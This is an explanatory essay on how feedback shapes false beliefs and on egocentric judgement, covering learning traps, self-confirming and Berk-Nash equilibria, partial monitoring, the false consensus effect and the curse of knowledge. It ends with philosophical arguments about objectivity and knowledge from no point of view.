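Suppose meeting a certain man is equally likely to be pleasant (+1) or unpleasant (−1). After three opportunities, acquaintances who can avoid him rate him at −1/3 on average, as in the table. Colleagues who share his office have to meet him all three times and rate him at 0 on average, although he treats everyone alike. Since people often can't avoid members of their own group, the same process can make them think worse of outsiders. *Undersociality*, a review of research on social contact, lists this unequal learning among the reasons why people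 are less sociable than would be good for them.

Whether a small early disadvantage lasts can depend on whether the feedback records successes or failures. Suppose an employer thinks that one worker, Ann, has a 51% chance of being talented and another, Beth, has a 50% chance. Each month he hires whoever seems more likely to be talented. In some jobs, talented workers have a 10% chance of a visible success each month and other workers never succeed. If Ann has no success in the first month, his estimate for her falls from 51% to 48%, so he hires Beth next. In other jobs, untalented workers have a 10% chance of a visible failure each month and talented workers never fail. If Ann doesn't fail in the first month, his estimate for her rises from 51% to 54%, and he hires Beth only if Ann later fails, which never happens if Ann is talented.

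Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici (2026), in *Early-Career Discrimination*, found that in jobs where employers mainly learn of failures, a little early discrimination grows into a large gap in lifetime earnings between groups of similar ability, but in jobs where employers learn of successes, the discrimination can correct itself. This difference persists in large labour markets.

### Beliefs that experience never contradicts

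A false belief can last even without bad luck. Suppose a farmer sells her crop locally for 1 each year. A merchant in the city would pay her 2, but she believes he would take the crop and pay nothing. So she never deals with him, and everything she expects to happen does happen.

In what game theorists call a self-confirming equilibrium, each player does what is best given her beliefs. Those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play, but they may be wrong about what would happen if somebody acted differently (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993, *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*).

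The definition allows the farmer to believe anything about the merchant. Fudenberg and Kamada (2015) note that it therefore omits what players can infer from knowing what others want. If the farmer knew that the merchant would lose his licence for cheating her, she could conclude, without ever sending him a crop, that he would pay.

Governments can hold false beliefs about policies they have never tried. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, call these beliefs "superstitions". They trace the economist Robert Lucas's warning that patterns seen under one policy may not hold under another, known as the Lucas critique, to the same sort of false belief. A government that expects too much of a new policy may adopt it and discover the error, but one that expects too little keeps the old policy and doesn't learn that it was wrong.

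The farmer would learn the truth if she sent the merchant one crop, because she already regards an honest merchant as possible. A learner whose model excludes the truth has a harder problem. Suppose a seller with no costs is sure that every extra dollar on her price loses her one sale a day. She thinks she sells $a-p$ items a day on average at price $p$, and that she only needs to estimate $a$. In fact, every extra dollar loses her two sales, and she sells $30-2p$ on average.

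At a price of $6, she sells 18 items and concludes that $a$ is 24. Her best price would then be half of that, $12. At $12 she sells only 6 items, so she lowers her estimate to 18 and her price to $9. If she keeps adjusting this way, she settles at $10 and sells 10 items a day, exactly as her model predicts with $a=20$. She earns $100 a day, but could earn $112.50 by charging $7.50.

Suppose she tries $7.50 for a day. She expects 12.5 sales on average and gets 15. She should conclude that customers care more about price than she thought, but her model doesn't allow for that. Instead, she concludes that $a$ is 22.5 and that she should charge $11.25, so accurate data has moved her further from the best price.

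Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe where such learners settle. Each player does what is best given her belief, and her belief is the one that best fits the results among those she considers possible. They measure how badly a belief fits by its Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$\sum_y q(y)\,\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

where $q(y)$ is the true probability of result $y$ under the player's actual choices and $p(y)$ is the probability she gives it. Since $q$ depends on her choices, so does the best fit. For the seller, the best estimate of $a$ is 24 if she charges $6 and 20 if she charges $10. Self-confirming equilibrium is the special case in which the true model is among those the player considers possible.

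### Beekeepers who avoid friendly bees

In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) use the term "learning trap" for a false belief that persists despite extensive experience. They produced one in the laboratory without random payoffs.

Participants played beekeepers and met 16 kinds of cartoon bee, which differed in four features, such as having stripes or spots, and antennae or none. Only one combination of two features, such as spots with antennae, made a bee dangerous. Harvesting honey from a friendly bee earned one point, and trying to harvest from a dangerous bee lost three. Participants could also avoid a bee, which left their score unchanged. After avoiding a bee, some participants learned whether it was friendly, while others, who got selective feedback, did not.

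Someone who gets stung by a spotted bee with antennae may conclude that all spotted bees sting. If she avoids all eight spotted kinds, she misses four friendly kinds and earns 8 points instead of 12 from every 16 bees. But she is never stung again, so she has no reason to doubt her rule.

*How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2024) reports that with selective feedback, about 45% of participants settled on a rule with only one feature and about 20% found the right rule. With full feedback, most people found the right rule. FORRT's replication record, *The limits of learning*, lists two successful replications. In one, the difference between the two kinds of feedback was 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in the original.

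In a 2015 simulation by Rich and Gureckis, the trap came from the combination of narrow attention and feedback that depended on the learner's own choices. The simulated learner gradually focused more on features that seemed useful. It fell into the trap with selective feedback, but not with the same amount of feedback about randomly chosen bees, so having less feedback was not enough to cause the problem. The learner also avoided the trap if it couldn't narrow its attention, although it then took longer to learn which bees to avoid.

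Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, varied the order of the first 24 bees. In one order, the early bees made a single feature look decisive. In another, participants met every type of friendly bee before the first dangerous one. The table shows which rules people used in the final test:

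| Order of the early bees | Selective feedback: one-feature rule | Selective feedback: right rule | Full feedback: one-feature rule | Full feedback: right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 21% | 48% | 5% | 72% |
| One feature looks decisive | 43% | 40% | 8% | 72% |
| All friendly types come first | 29% | 54% | 4% | 84% |

An unlucky order doubled the number of trapped learners under selective feedback but made little difference under full feedback. Learners were trapped no less often with the order meant to prevent it than with a random order, so a good start protects them less than one might hope.

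Li, Gureckis and Hayes (2021), in *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?*, reversed the payoffs. People now lost a point for harvesting from most bees and gained three only from those with the special combination. By the end, the odds that someone with selective feedback used the right rule instead of a one-feature rule were about eight times as high as with the original payoffs. Li and colleagues suggest that frequent losses made people pay more attention. A simpler explanation is that someone with a one-feature rule now harvests from eight kinds of bee and gets stung by four of them, so her own experience can correct her overrating of those four.

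### Treating the visible cases as all the cases

People could protect themselves by asking which cases they haven't seen and why, but they often don't, a mistake called selection neglect. Denrell gives the example of online reviews. If shoppers avoid products with poor reviews, those products get few new reviews, so a low average caused by early bad luck persists. A reader who takes that average at face value overlooks the shoppers who stayed away because of it.

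Benjamin Enke tested for this mistake in *What You See Is All There Is* (2020). Participants estimated the average of some random numbers. Each participant first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. Computerized sources then passed on more numbers, but only those on the same side of 100 as the guess. Participants knew this rule, so they could infer that a silent source had a number on the other side.

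Suppose the possible numbers are 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, all equally likely. Someone guesses "above", sees 110, 130 and 150, and hears nothing from three other sources. The three visible numbers average 130, but each silent source must have 50, 70 or 90, which average 70. The best estimate of the average of all six is therefore 100.

Enke compared these participants with others who also received a rough version of the missing numbers. A substantial share of those who didn't receive it averaged only the numbers they could see. Further versions of the experiment suggested that many of them never thought of the missing numbers. The mistake was more common in more complicated problems, so it isn't just a fixed habit.

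People can also fill in the missing cases with what they already believe. After the 2015 bee experiment, Rich and Gureckis asked their 101 participants what percentage of the hives had been dangerous. The correct answer was 25%. Participants with full feedback said 28% on average and those with selective feedback said 36%, a difference just short of statistical significance. If the second group had counted only the outcomes they saw, they would probably have guessed too low, because by the end they rarely approached dangerous bees. They seem to have counted many of the bees they avoided as dangerous. Rich and Gureckis cite earlier evidence that people may remember an expected outcome as if it had happened. If so, avoiding a friendly bee strengthens a person's belief that it was dangerous.

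### What it costs to find out

To correct this kind of mistake, a learner has to try something it believes isn't worth trying. The loss can be small. A beekeeper who avoids all spotted bees could start approaching them at random. On average, she would get stung once, losing three points, before she earned a point from a friendly one. She would then be down two points but know that her rule was wrong, and the right rule earns four more points from every 16 bees. She doesn't try because she expects to lose three points on every spotted bee.

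Sometimes it is sensible not to find out whether an unfamiliar option is better. Suppose a traveller who has a usual restaurant sees a new one. She thinks there is a 10% chance that its meals are all one point better than her usual ones and a 90% chance that they are all one point worse, and she will know which after one meal. If she has $n$ meals left, trying it changes her total by $0.1n-0.9$ points on average, so it is worth trying only if she has at least ten meals left. Even a long future may not justify enough experimenting to find the best option. Michael Rothschild showed in 1974 that a seller who experiments optimally can settle on the wrong price forever if she values later profits less than earlier ones.

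Young children may be less prone to these traps because they explore more. In a similar task, Liquin and Gopnik found that four- and five-year-olds tried more of the options at first than adults did, and fell into the trap less often.

Watching somebody else can also prompt a learner to explore. In an experiment by Budiono and colleagues, none of the 19 trapped beekeepers who continued alone found the right rule. About a third of another 25 found it after watching the choices of a computer-controlled partner who used it, even though they never saw what the partner earned. *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning* (Hayes, Young and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method, and nearly 40% found the right rule. Of the trapped learners who watched someone use the same wrong rule as they did, 93% kept it.

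In both experiments, most trapped learners who saw the right rule in use still didn't adopt it. Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2025) confirmed this over five experiments in *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps*. The main obstacle was working out the partner's rule from the partner's choices, for example why the partner approached a spotted bee.

### When no strategy can find the best action

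All these learners would see the payoff directly if they tried the right option, but feedback is often less direct. A shopkeeper who sets a price sees whether a customer buys, but not the most the customer would have paid. Partial monitoring is the mathematical study of such cases. In each round, the learner chooses an action $a$ and the world produces an outcome $o$. The learner suffers a loss $\ell_a(o)$ but sees only a signal $H(a,o)$, which may not reveal the loss. It knows the tables of losses and signals. Its regret is how much more it loses over $T$ rounds than it would have lost by always choosing the single best action.

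Suppose a donor gives to charity A or charity B each month. One of them can do more good that month, and choosing the other counts as a loss of 1. Both send the same thank-you letter whatever happens. In one possible world, A is the better choice in 60% of months, and in another, B is. The donor gets the same letters in both worlds, so any strategy leads to the same donations in both. If she gives to A in a share $q$ of months, her regret, the average monthly loss beyond that of always giving to the usually better charity, is $0.2(1-q)$ in the first world and $0.2q$ in the second. These add up to 0.2, so in at least one of the worlds her regret is 0.1 or more per month, however long she keeps giving.

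No amount of exploration would help her, much as no series of moves tells the robot which of two indistinguishable cells it is in. In general, learning is possible only if the signals contain enough information to compare the actions. For every two actions that could each be the only best one, there must be numbers $w_b$, depending only on the signals, such that for every outcome $o$

$$\ell_a(o)-\ell_{a'}(o)=\sum_b w_b\big(H(b,o)\big)$$

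The sum runs over all the actions $b$, including bad ones. If the equation has a solution, the learner can estimate the difference between two actions' losses by trying various actions and averaging the numbers attached to the signals. The donor's equation has no solution. The left side is −1 when A is better and +1 when B is better, but the right side can't change because her letters are always the same.

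Suppose the donor can spend a month's donation on an audit that reveals which charity was the better choice that month. The equation then has a solution, because we can assign the numbers −1 and +1 to the audit's two results. But each audit costs her a donation. After $n$ audits, her estimate is off by about $1/\sqrt n$, so she may lose about $T/\sqrt n$ over the remaining months. This loss balances the cost of the audits when $n$ is about $T^{2/3}$.

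She can do better if charity A sends its own donors the same information, because she then learns by giving to A, which may be the best choice anyway. If A is worse by a small amount $\Delta$ per month, she needs about $1/\Delta^2$ months to notice and loses about $1/\Delta$ in total. If $\Delta$ is below $1/\sqrt T$, she may never notice, but she then loses less than $\sqrt T$ overall.

In 2014, Gábor Bartók and colleagues proved that all such problems with finitely many actions and outcomes fall into four classes. In the easiest class, one action is always best and there is nothing to learn. The donor's three situations belong to the other classes, here with constant and logarithmic factors left out:

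| What the donor can learn from | Growth of regret | After a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from charity A | $\sqrt T$ | 1,000 |
| Audits that cost a donation | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 |
| Identical letters | $T$ | 1,000,000 |

The bee task belongs in the first row, because harvesting from a bee is how people learn about it and may also be the best action. In principle, people should find it one of the easier problems. But the theory assumes that the learner has the right tables and explores enough. The trapped beekeepers stopped exploring too early. The seller who is sure that each dollar she adds to her price loses her one sale has the wrong table, so she would misread her results however many prices she tried.

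## Why do people take their own view for the whole picture?

A beekeeper who avoids every spotted bee gets no sign that she is missing honey, but she could still ask other beekeepers. Psychologists have found that people often judge as if what they know were all there is to know, or as if others thought as they do, even though living among people with different experiences and conclusions should remind them that their own view is partial. Some of these judgements are mistakes, but others are sensible guesses by people with little other information.

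### Who would wear the sign?

Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The “False Consensus Effect”*, asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a large sandwich board. Half were given a board that read "Eat at Joe's", and the rest one that read "Repent". They could refuse and still get their course credit. After deciding privately, each student estimated how many others would agree. Exactly half of those asked to wear the "Repent" board agreed. On average, those who agreed thought 63.5% of students would do the same, while those who refused thought about 23% would agree.

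Another 320 students read one of four stories that ended in a choice. In one, a man outside a supermarket asks a shopper what she thinks of the store, then reveals that he filmed her praise and wants to use it in a commercial. In another, a driver gets a speeding ticket with several details wrong and can pay $20 or go to court. In all four stories, students who would choose an option thought it was more common than the other students did.

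Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, tried to replicate 28 psychological findings in samples from 36 countries and territories. Only 15 held up, but both of the stories they reused did, with over 7,000 participants each and bigger gaps than in 1977:

| Choice | Year | Estimate by those who would make it | Estimate by those who wouldn't | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appear in the commercial | 1977 | 75.6% | 57.3% | 18.3 |
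| Appear in the commercial | 2018 | 69.2% | 43.4% | 25.8 |
| Pay the speeding fine | 1977 | 71.8% | 51.7% | 20.1 |
| Pay the speeding fine | 2018 | 72.5% | 48.8% | 23.7 |
| Wear "Eat at Joe's" | 1977 | 60.8% | 43.3% | 17.5 |
| Wear "Repent" | 1977 | 63.5% | 23.3% | 40.2 |

Ross and colleagues named this the false consensus effect. People can show it even when they know they are in the minority. Someone who walks a tightrope between skyscrapers knows that few people would join her, but she probably thinks the walk is less strange than other people do. In the sandwich-board experiment, students who refused also drew stronger conclusions about the character of a person who agreed than of one who refused, while students who agreed drew about equally strong conclusions about both.

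Later studies also found the effect outside universities. Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári's *False Consensus Effect* describes a 2024 study in which perceptions of public opinion among people such as lobbyists and journalists systematically reflected their own views.

### A sample of one

If two groups give different estimates of the same percentage, at least one must be wrong. Ross and colleagues took such differences as evidence of a bias. The psychologist Robyn Dawes replied in 1989 that both groups could be reasoning soundly from different evidence.

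Suppose a student has no idea how many people would wear the sign, so every share $p$ from 0 to 1 seems equally likely to her. Her best estimate is 1/2. Then she asks herself whether she would wear it, and the answer is yes. She is a member of the population, so she has just learned how one member would choose. That outcome is more likely if $p$ is high, and by Bayes' rule each possible share now counts in proportion to its size. Her new estimate is

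$$E[p \mid \text{yes}] = \frac{\int_0^1 p \cdot p\,dp}{\int_0^1 p\,dp} = \frac{1/3}{1/2} = \frac{2}{3}$$

A student who would refuse gets 1/3 by the same reasoning. The two estimates are 33 points apart, though neither student has made a mistake. All but one of the gaps in the table are smaller. Dawes (1999) complained that even some psychology professors don't understand that a single observation is evidence of how common something is. He also complained that this inference is called a false consensus effect when the observation is about oneself.

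The 33-point gap depends on the student starting out completely ignorant. If she knows $n$ people's choices, including her own, and $k$ of them would wear the sign, her estimate should be $(k+1)/(n+2)$. Her own choice matters less as she learns more people's choices. If two students choose differently but know the same $m$ other people's choices, the justified gap between their estimates is $1/(m+3)$, which is 20 points when $m$ is 2 and about 4 points when $m$ is 20.

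Most of the gaps in the table are therefore about what we would expect from people who know how one, two or three others would choose. We can't tell how much the students knew about each other's willingness to wear a sandwich board, so these experiments can't show whether they gave their own choices too much weight. The 40-point gap for "Repent" is larger than Dawes's calculation allows with a uniform starting point, but it comes from only 40 students.

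### One's own answer against a stranger's

A better test also gives people someone else's answer. *The False Consensus Effect* (Engelmann and Strobel, 2004) proposes calling consensus false only if people give their own decision more weight than that of a randomly chosen person from the same population.

In *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, Krueger and Clement (1994) asked 97 students whether they agreed with the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly" and what percentage of people would agree. The students also learned how another participant, supposedly picked at random, had answered. Students who agreed when the other person disagreed estimated that 59% of people would agree, while those who disagreed when the other person agreed estimated 47%. Both groups knew of one person who agreed and one who disagreed, so their estimates should have been about the same. Overall, a student's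 own answer shifted the estimate by 21 percentage points, and the stranger's answer shifted it by less than 10.

In another experiment, 222 students imagined the sandwich-board study and heard that 20 randomly chosen participants had all agreed to wear the sign. By Dawes's formula, students who would also agree should have estimated agreement at 22/23, or 96%, and those who would refuse at 21/23, or 91%. Their estimates were 67% and 52%. Both groups gave far too little weight to the 20 strangers' choices, and the gap between their estimates was more than three times as large as it should have been.

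A student who doubted that the 20 were a random sample could reasonably have discounted them and given more weight to her own choice. But Krueger and Clement also found evidence that people don't normally reason in Dawes's way. They asked 97 other students to imagine an urn of red and blue chips in which every mixture was equally likely. After one blue chip was drawn, the estimated share of blue should have risen to 2/3, but three quarters of the students stayed at 50%. If students ignore a single chip, the value of a sample of one probably isn't why they rely on their own choices to estimate other people's, so Dawes's calculation can justify their estimates but probably doesn't describe how they reached them.

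Neither warnings nor feedback reliably reduced the bias. Krueger and Clement had 122 students estimate how many people would agree with each of 40 statements. Some first read an explanation of the bias, some saw the correct percentage after every estimate, and some got both. More recently, *A Replication of Stern, West, and Schmitt (2014)* found that liberals, moderates and conservatives all overestimated agreement within their own group, conservatives most of all.

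*The False Consensus Effect Disappears* (Engelmann and Strobel, 2000) describes an experiment that eliminated a bias Krueger and Clement had called "ineradicable". Groups of 16 people made choices such as whether to take their payment now or wait a month for 10% more. In half the rounds, they saw the choices of four randomly chosen members, then estimated those of the other eleven and earned money for correct estimates. They gave their own choice less weight than the choices of the four others, whereas the bias would have led them to give it more.

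Engelmann and Strobel then made the bias reappear by making the information slightly harder to find. Participants in groups of four started with €10 each. Anyone could call for a lottery, which took €2 from every member and gave €10 to one of them at random. Participants then estimated how many of the 12 people in three other groups had called for a lottery, and earned €15 if they got the exact number.

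Some participants saw how many lotteries their own group had held. In all but one of the groups with mixed choices, those who had called for a lottery gave lower estimates than those who hadn't, the opposite of a false consensus effect. Other participants saw only their own payoff. Someone who ended up with €16 could work out that there had been two lotteries, because she had paid €4 and won €10. Most of these participants seem not to have thought of this, and the false consensus effect appeared in every mixed group.

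Engelmann and Strobel attribute the error to poor use of information, not egocentricity. The two explanations are hard to separate here, since a person's own choice was the only information that took no effort to retrieve. But their results show that people will give strangers' choices proper weight, or even too much, when they can see those choices and a good estimate earns them money.

### Knowing what someone else doesn't

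Dawes's argument doesn't justify projecting something you know the other person lacks. In 1990, Elizabeth Newton, a doctoral student at Stanford, had people tap out the rhythms of well-known songs on a table while listeners tried to name them. The tappers expected listeners to recognize about half of the songs, but the listeners recognized only 3 out of 120. The tappers knew that the listeners couldn't hear the melody in the tappers' heads, but they badly underestimated how much difference that made.

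The economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber named this mistake the curse of knowledge in 1989. In their experiments, people who knew how companies had performed tried to predict the forecasts of people who didn't. Their predictions leaned towards the real results, even though this lost them money. Trading in a market reduced the bias by about half.

People can also briefly forget what someone else can't see. In *Taking Perspective in Conversation* (Keysar, Barr and colleagues, 2000), a speaker and a listener sit on opposite sides of a set of shelves. Some compartments have a back panel, so only the listener can see into them. The speaker might ask for "the small candle" when the listener can see three candles, the smallest of them in a closed compartment. The speaker must mean the smaller of the other two. Eye tracking showed that listeners considered objects the speaker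 couldn't see, and then had to correct themselves using what they knew about the speaker's view.

Listeners sometimes reach for the wrong object, which is a more serious mistake than first glancing at the wrong candle. In a 2003 version by Keysar, Shuhong Lin and Barr, the listener hid a roll of tape in a bag, and the speaker later asked for "the tape", meaning a cassette tape that both could see. About 70% of listeners tried to move the bag at least once.

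Researchers still disagree about what the glances reveal. Barr and colleagues (2025), in *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real time language comprehension*, report that later studies found that listeners use shared knowledge from the earliest moments of understanding. A more recent view is that listeners weigh both perspectives at once, and that the weights depend on the situation. Barr and colleagues point out that this is hard to reconcile with evidence that shared knowledge has little or no effect on simpler processes, such as calling to mind a word's possible meanings. The word "tape" may simply draw attention to any tape in sight. If so, reaching for the bag is still evidence that the listener has forgotten who can see what, but a glance isn't.

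### Half of the facts

The tappers and the listeners knew more than their partners, but people who know less can be just as sure of themselves. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, had 1,261 Americans read about a school whose water supply was drying up. The school could merge with another or stay separate and hope for rain. Every group of participants read one neutral point. The first group also read three arguments for merging and three for staying separate, the second only the three for merging, and the third only the three for staying separate.

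Readers with about half of the information rated it as adequate as readers with all of it did, and felt just as competent to decide. They were also more confident, at 71 on a scale of 100 against 65. What they had read strongly affected their advice:

| Arguments in the article | Recommended merging | Thought others would decide as they did |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 55% | 62% |
| For merging only | 88% | 68% |
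| For staying separate only | 23% | 65% |

The equal ratings are less surprising than they sound. The adequacy rating combined five questions, including how relevant, believable and trustworthy the information was, and four good points can be as trustworthy as seven. Gehlbach and colleagues acknowledge that the half-informed readers had no way of knowing that another article existed. Readers also reported having questions left and were fairly curious to read more, so they didn't think they knew everything. But someone who reads arguments for only one side of a difficult choice could suspect that another side exists, and that suspicion ought to make her less confident than a reader who has seen both.

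Gehlbach and colleagues take the last column as a sign of false consensus because all three figures are above 50%. Yet all three are close to the 2/3 that Dawes would recommend to someone with no evidence except their own view. Their accuracy depends on which other people the readers had in mind. Two randomly chosen readers of the article for merging would agree 79% of the time, and two readers of the article against it 65% of the time, so these groups either underestimated agreement among people with the same information or got it exactly right. They would have agreed with readers who had seen both sides only 54% and 47% of the time, respectively. If they made a mistake, it was to treat people with the same limited information as typical of everyone.

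### Starting from one's own view

Nicholas Epley and colleagues proposed in 2004 that people work out what someone else thinks by starting from their own view and adjusting it until the answer seems plausible. Because they stop at the first plausible answer, they usually adjust too little. In the experiments, people judged, for example, whether a stranger would take a message as sarcastic. They took longer to say that the other person would see things differently than to say that the other person would see things the same way. They were more egocentric when hurried and less so when accuracy earned them money.

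A related experiment by Epley, Carey Morewedge and Keysar gave the shelf task to children and adults. Both groups were equally quick to look at the object that fitted the instruction from their own side, but the adults corrected themselves faster. Growing up seems to improve people's ability to correct for their own view more than it reduces their tendency to start from it.

Dana Samson and colleagues reported in 2010 that another person's view gets in the way even when nobody has asked about it, which suggests that people don't always start from their own view. Participants saw a picture of a room with dots on the walls and a human figure facing one wall, and had to say how many dots they themselves could see. They were slower when the figure could see a different number.

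Cecilia Heyes and others suspected that the figure was merely directing attention to one wall. In 2014, she and her colleagues replaced it with an arrow, which can't see, and people slowed down just as much. Researchers then put either transparent or opaque goggles on the figure. One team found interference only when the figure could see through the goggles, but in 2017 Jane Conway and colleagues found no such difference in two larger experiments. The evidence that people automatically compute what others see is therefore weak. Even if they do, tracking which dots someone can see is much easier than tracking what a song sounds like to someone who hears only taps.

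Epley's account allows for people to move away from their starting point when better information arrives. In another version of the lottery experiment, participants estimated their own group's choices before learning them. These first estimates leaned towards their own choices, but their later estimates were no more biased than those of people who hadn't made a first estimate. Gehlbach and colleagues expected half-informed readers to stick with their advice after reading the missing arguments. About two thirds did, but enough switched that 52% ended up in favour of merging, close to the 55% among those who had seen both sides from the start.

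### Taking one's view for the facts

The psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward put more weight on what people believe about their own perception. They argued in 1996 that people are naive realists, who assume that they see things as they are and that any reasonable person with the same information would agree. Someone who disagrees must then be uninformed, irrational or biased. (Philosophers use "naive realism" for a theory of perception, which is a different matter.)

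This helps explain why people project their choices onto others. The supermarket story doesn't describe the man with the camera crew. A reader who imagines him as charming will probably agree to appear in the commercial, while one who imagines him as pushy will refuse. If each forgets that she imagined what he was like, she will expect others to respond to him as she does. Ross and colleagues suggested this explanation in 1977, and *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) found that people projected their choices more on questions that left more room for interpretation.

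People can also misjudge each other because one can't see what the other sees, even if they would interpret it the same way. Gehlbach and colleagues describe a driver who honks at a car in front that hasn't moved from a stop sign, then sees a mother with a pushchair come out from in front of it. Both drivers agree that nobody should run over a pedestrian, but the one behind couldn't see her.

### Missing facts leave no trace

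Nothing in the second driver's view showed where the pedestrian was. A person's confidence depends on the evidence she has in mind, so evidence she has never seen can't lower it. *Inter-Item Differences in Metacognitive Judgments* describes experiments in which people chose between two answers and rated how sure they were. They were surer of popular answers whether or not those answers were right, so on questions that most people got wrong, higher confidence went with wrong answers. The proposed explanation is that people think of a few clues and feel surer the more those clues agree. Readers who saw arguments for only one side would feel sure for the same reason.

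This explanation fits the driver, the half-informed readers and the people who overlooked what they could learn from their lottery payoff. The tappers and the listener who reaches for the bag already know what the other person is missing, so the explanation doesn't fit them. Epley's account fits their mistakes better, because they have the information they need to adjust but don't adjust enough.

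People can sometimes discover for themselves that their view is incomplete. Many believe they understand how a toilet works until they try to explain it and find a gap they hadn't noticed. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* uses this example to illustrate the illusion of explanatory depth. Gehlbach and colleagues suggest a similar habit of listing one's open questions in a disagreement before judging the other side. They haven't yet tested whether this works, and people can list only the questions they think to ask.

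## Can there be knowledge from no point of view?

A driver who can't see why the car in front has stopped can get out and look. She then sees a pedestrian, but her new view is also partial. Philosophers disagree about whether people can keep correcting their views like this until their knowledge no longer depends on any point of view.

### Stepping back by degrees

In *The Limits of Objectivity*, Thomas Nagel (1979) describes objectivity as a method. A person steps back from her view of something and forms a new conception that includes the old view and its relation to the world. The old view now counts as an appearance, which the new conception can confirm or correct. She can then step back from the new conception in the same way.

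Nagel describes three steps toward an objective view of the physical world. People first realize that they perceive things because those things act on their bodies. They then notice that the properties causing these perceptions also have other effects, and can exist when nobody perceives them, so the properties need not resemble how they appear. A hot stove feels hot, but it also melts butter in an empty kitchen. Finally, people try to describe the properties without relying on how they appear to humans or any other creature. Physicists describe the stove's heat as the motion of molecules, and a being with no sense of temperature could understand this description if it knew enough mathematics.

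Nagel thinks the method can also be used on minds, but only up to a point. Scientists might develop general concepts for the experiences of very different animals and still not know exactly how scrambled eggs taste to a cockroach. Nagel thinks the taste is still real, so some of reality can't be understood objectively, and anyone giving an objective account has to admit that it is incomplete.

Bernard Williams thought that the idea of knowledge leads to a view of this kind. In his 1978 book on Descartes, he started from the idea that what we know is "there anyway", whether or not anybody knows it. New Humanist explains his next step with two people, A and B, who both know something about the world but represent it differently. To understand how they can both represent the same reality, we need a conception of the world that includes A, B and their representations. Williams used the term "absolute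 conception" for a conception that could do this for every representation.

It is hard to say what this conception would contain. In *Pure Enquiry, the Absolute Conception, and Convergence*, Cottingham (2025) sets out Williams's dilemma. If we say only that reality is whatever A and B represent, we haven't said what it is like. If we describe it, we have produced one more representation, and we need a reason to rank it above the others. Descartes relied on God to guarantee that clear thinking leads to the truth. Williams turned instead to Charles Peirce's idea that inquirers will converge on one view in the long run. Williams thought science could provide that view because its concepts need not reflect anyone's local interests, tastes or senses.

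Cottingham objects that Williams also accepted Darwin's account of human origins. If all our faculties evolved because they helped our ancestors survive, we seem to have no guarantee that even our most basic reasoning leads to the truth. This is a fair objection to anyone who promises convergence, but Descartes had no guarantee either, because he had to trust his reasoning to prove that God exists.

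### Moore's argument

The philosopher A. W. Moore has defended Williams's conclusion in detail. In *Points of View* (Moore, 1997), he calls a representation absolute if its content can be combined with that of any other possible representation "by simple addition". If one person says "I am English" and another says "I am German", nobody can combine what they said into "I am English and I am German". Similarly, if two robots are on a ring of cells, one beside a door and the other beside a wall, their representations "there is a door here" and "there is a wall here" can't be combined by simple addition. An engineer with a plan of the ring can combine the information by replacing "here" with cell numbers, so that there is a door in cell 1 and a wall in cell 2.

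Moore later restated the argument in *Realism and the Absolute Conception*, a chapter of Thomas's *Bernard Williams* (2007). It has roughly four steps:

1. All knowledge is of a single reality, which exists independently of being known.
2. It is possible in principle to form one conception of this reality that shows what makes every item of knowledge true, in a way that helps explain how any two items fit together.
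3. A conception from a particular point of view could not do this for knowledge from an incompatible point of view.
4. So the conception in step 2 is not from any point of view.

Step 2 needs the word "one" because, if there were a different conception for each pair of items, each could explain how its pair fitted together while having its own point of view, and step 4 would not follow. Moore gets from a single reality to a single conception by assuming that people can, in principle, conceive of reality as the single thing it is.

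The conception could be stated using different sets of concepts. Moore borrows an analogy from W. V. Quine, in which two people want to know the diameter of a sphere that they can't get inside. One measures it with calipers, and the other measures the circumference with a tape and divides by pi. Two scientific theories might likewise use different concepts, and each could explain what makes the other true. This partly answers Hilary Putnam, who wrote in his *Reply to Bernard Williams* that it is a "metaphysical fantasy" to think any single vocabulary could completely describe the world. Moore's conception still has to imply everything people know, even if it doesn't contain all their concepts, and Putnam could reject that requirement too.

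Critics mostly reject step 1. Jerry Fodor, who reviewed *Points of View* in the London Review of Books, pointed out that relativists won't accept this step. Followers of Thomas Kuhn, for example, hold that scientists with radically different theories live in different worlds. Fodor himself accepted objectivity, but he thought Moore had made it look difficult by conceding that the content of every thought depends on an outlook. Fodor's counterexample was that his cat has long whiskers regardless of anyone's perspective.

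Moore admits that he can't prove step 1. In *One World* (Moore, 2016), he considers tensism, his name for the view that each moment has facts of its own. "It is humid today" would then state a fact that nobody can state tomorrow, because "it was humid yesterday" states a different one. Moore replies to such views that if some facts lay outside our world, it would be hard to say what made them real instead of merely possible. This makes step 1 attractive.

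Even with a single reality, some facts seem hard to state from no point of view. In *The Metaphysics of Perspective*, Moore accepts that referring to a particular object requires a point of view. To convey without one that the earth is 93 million miles from the sun, he suggests describing a kind of planet that includes the earth and a kind of star that includes the sun, then saying that any planet of the first kind is that far from a star of the second. This would work even if the universe contained an exact copy of the solar system, since "any planet" would cover both earths, but a person could not learn from it which earth she was standing on.

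### The shopper and the two gods

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), John Perry (not Ralph Barton Perry) showed how much this kind of ignorance matters. He describes following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with a torn bag. The trail gets thicker, but he never catches up with anyone. Then he realizes that the torn bag is in his own cart and stops to straighten it.

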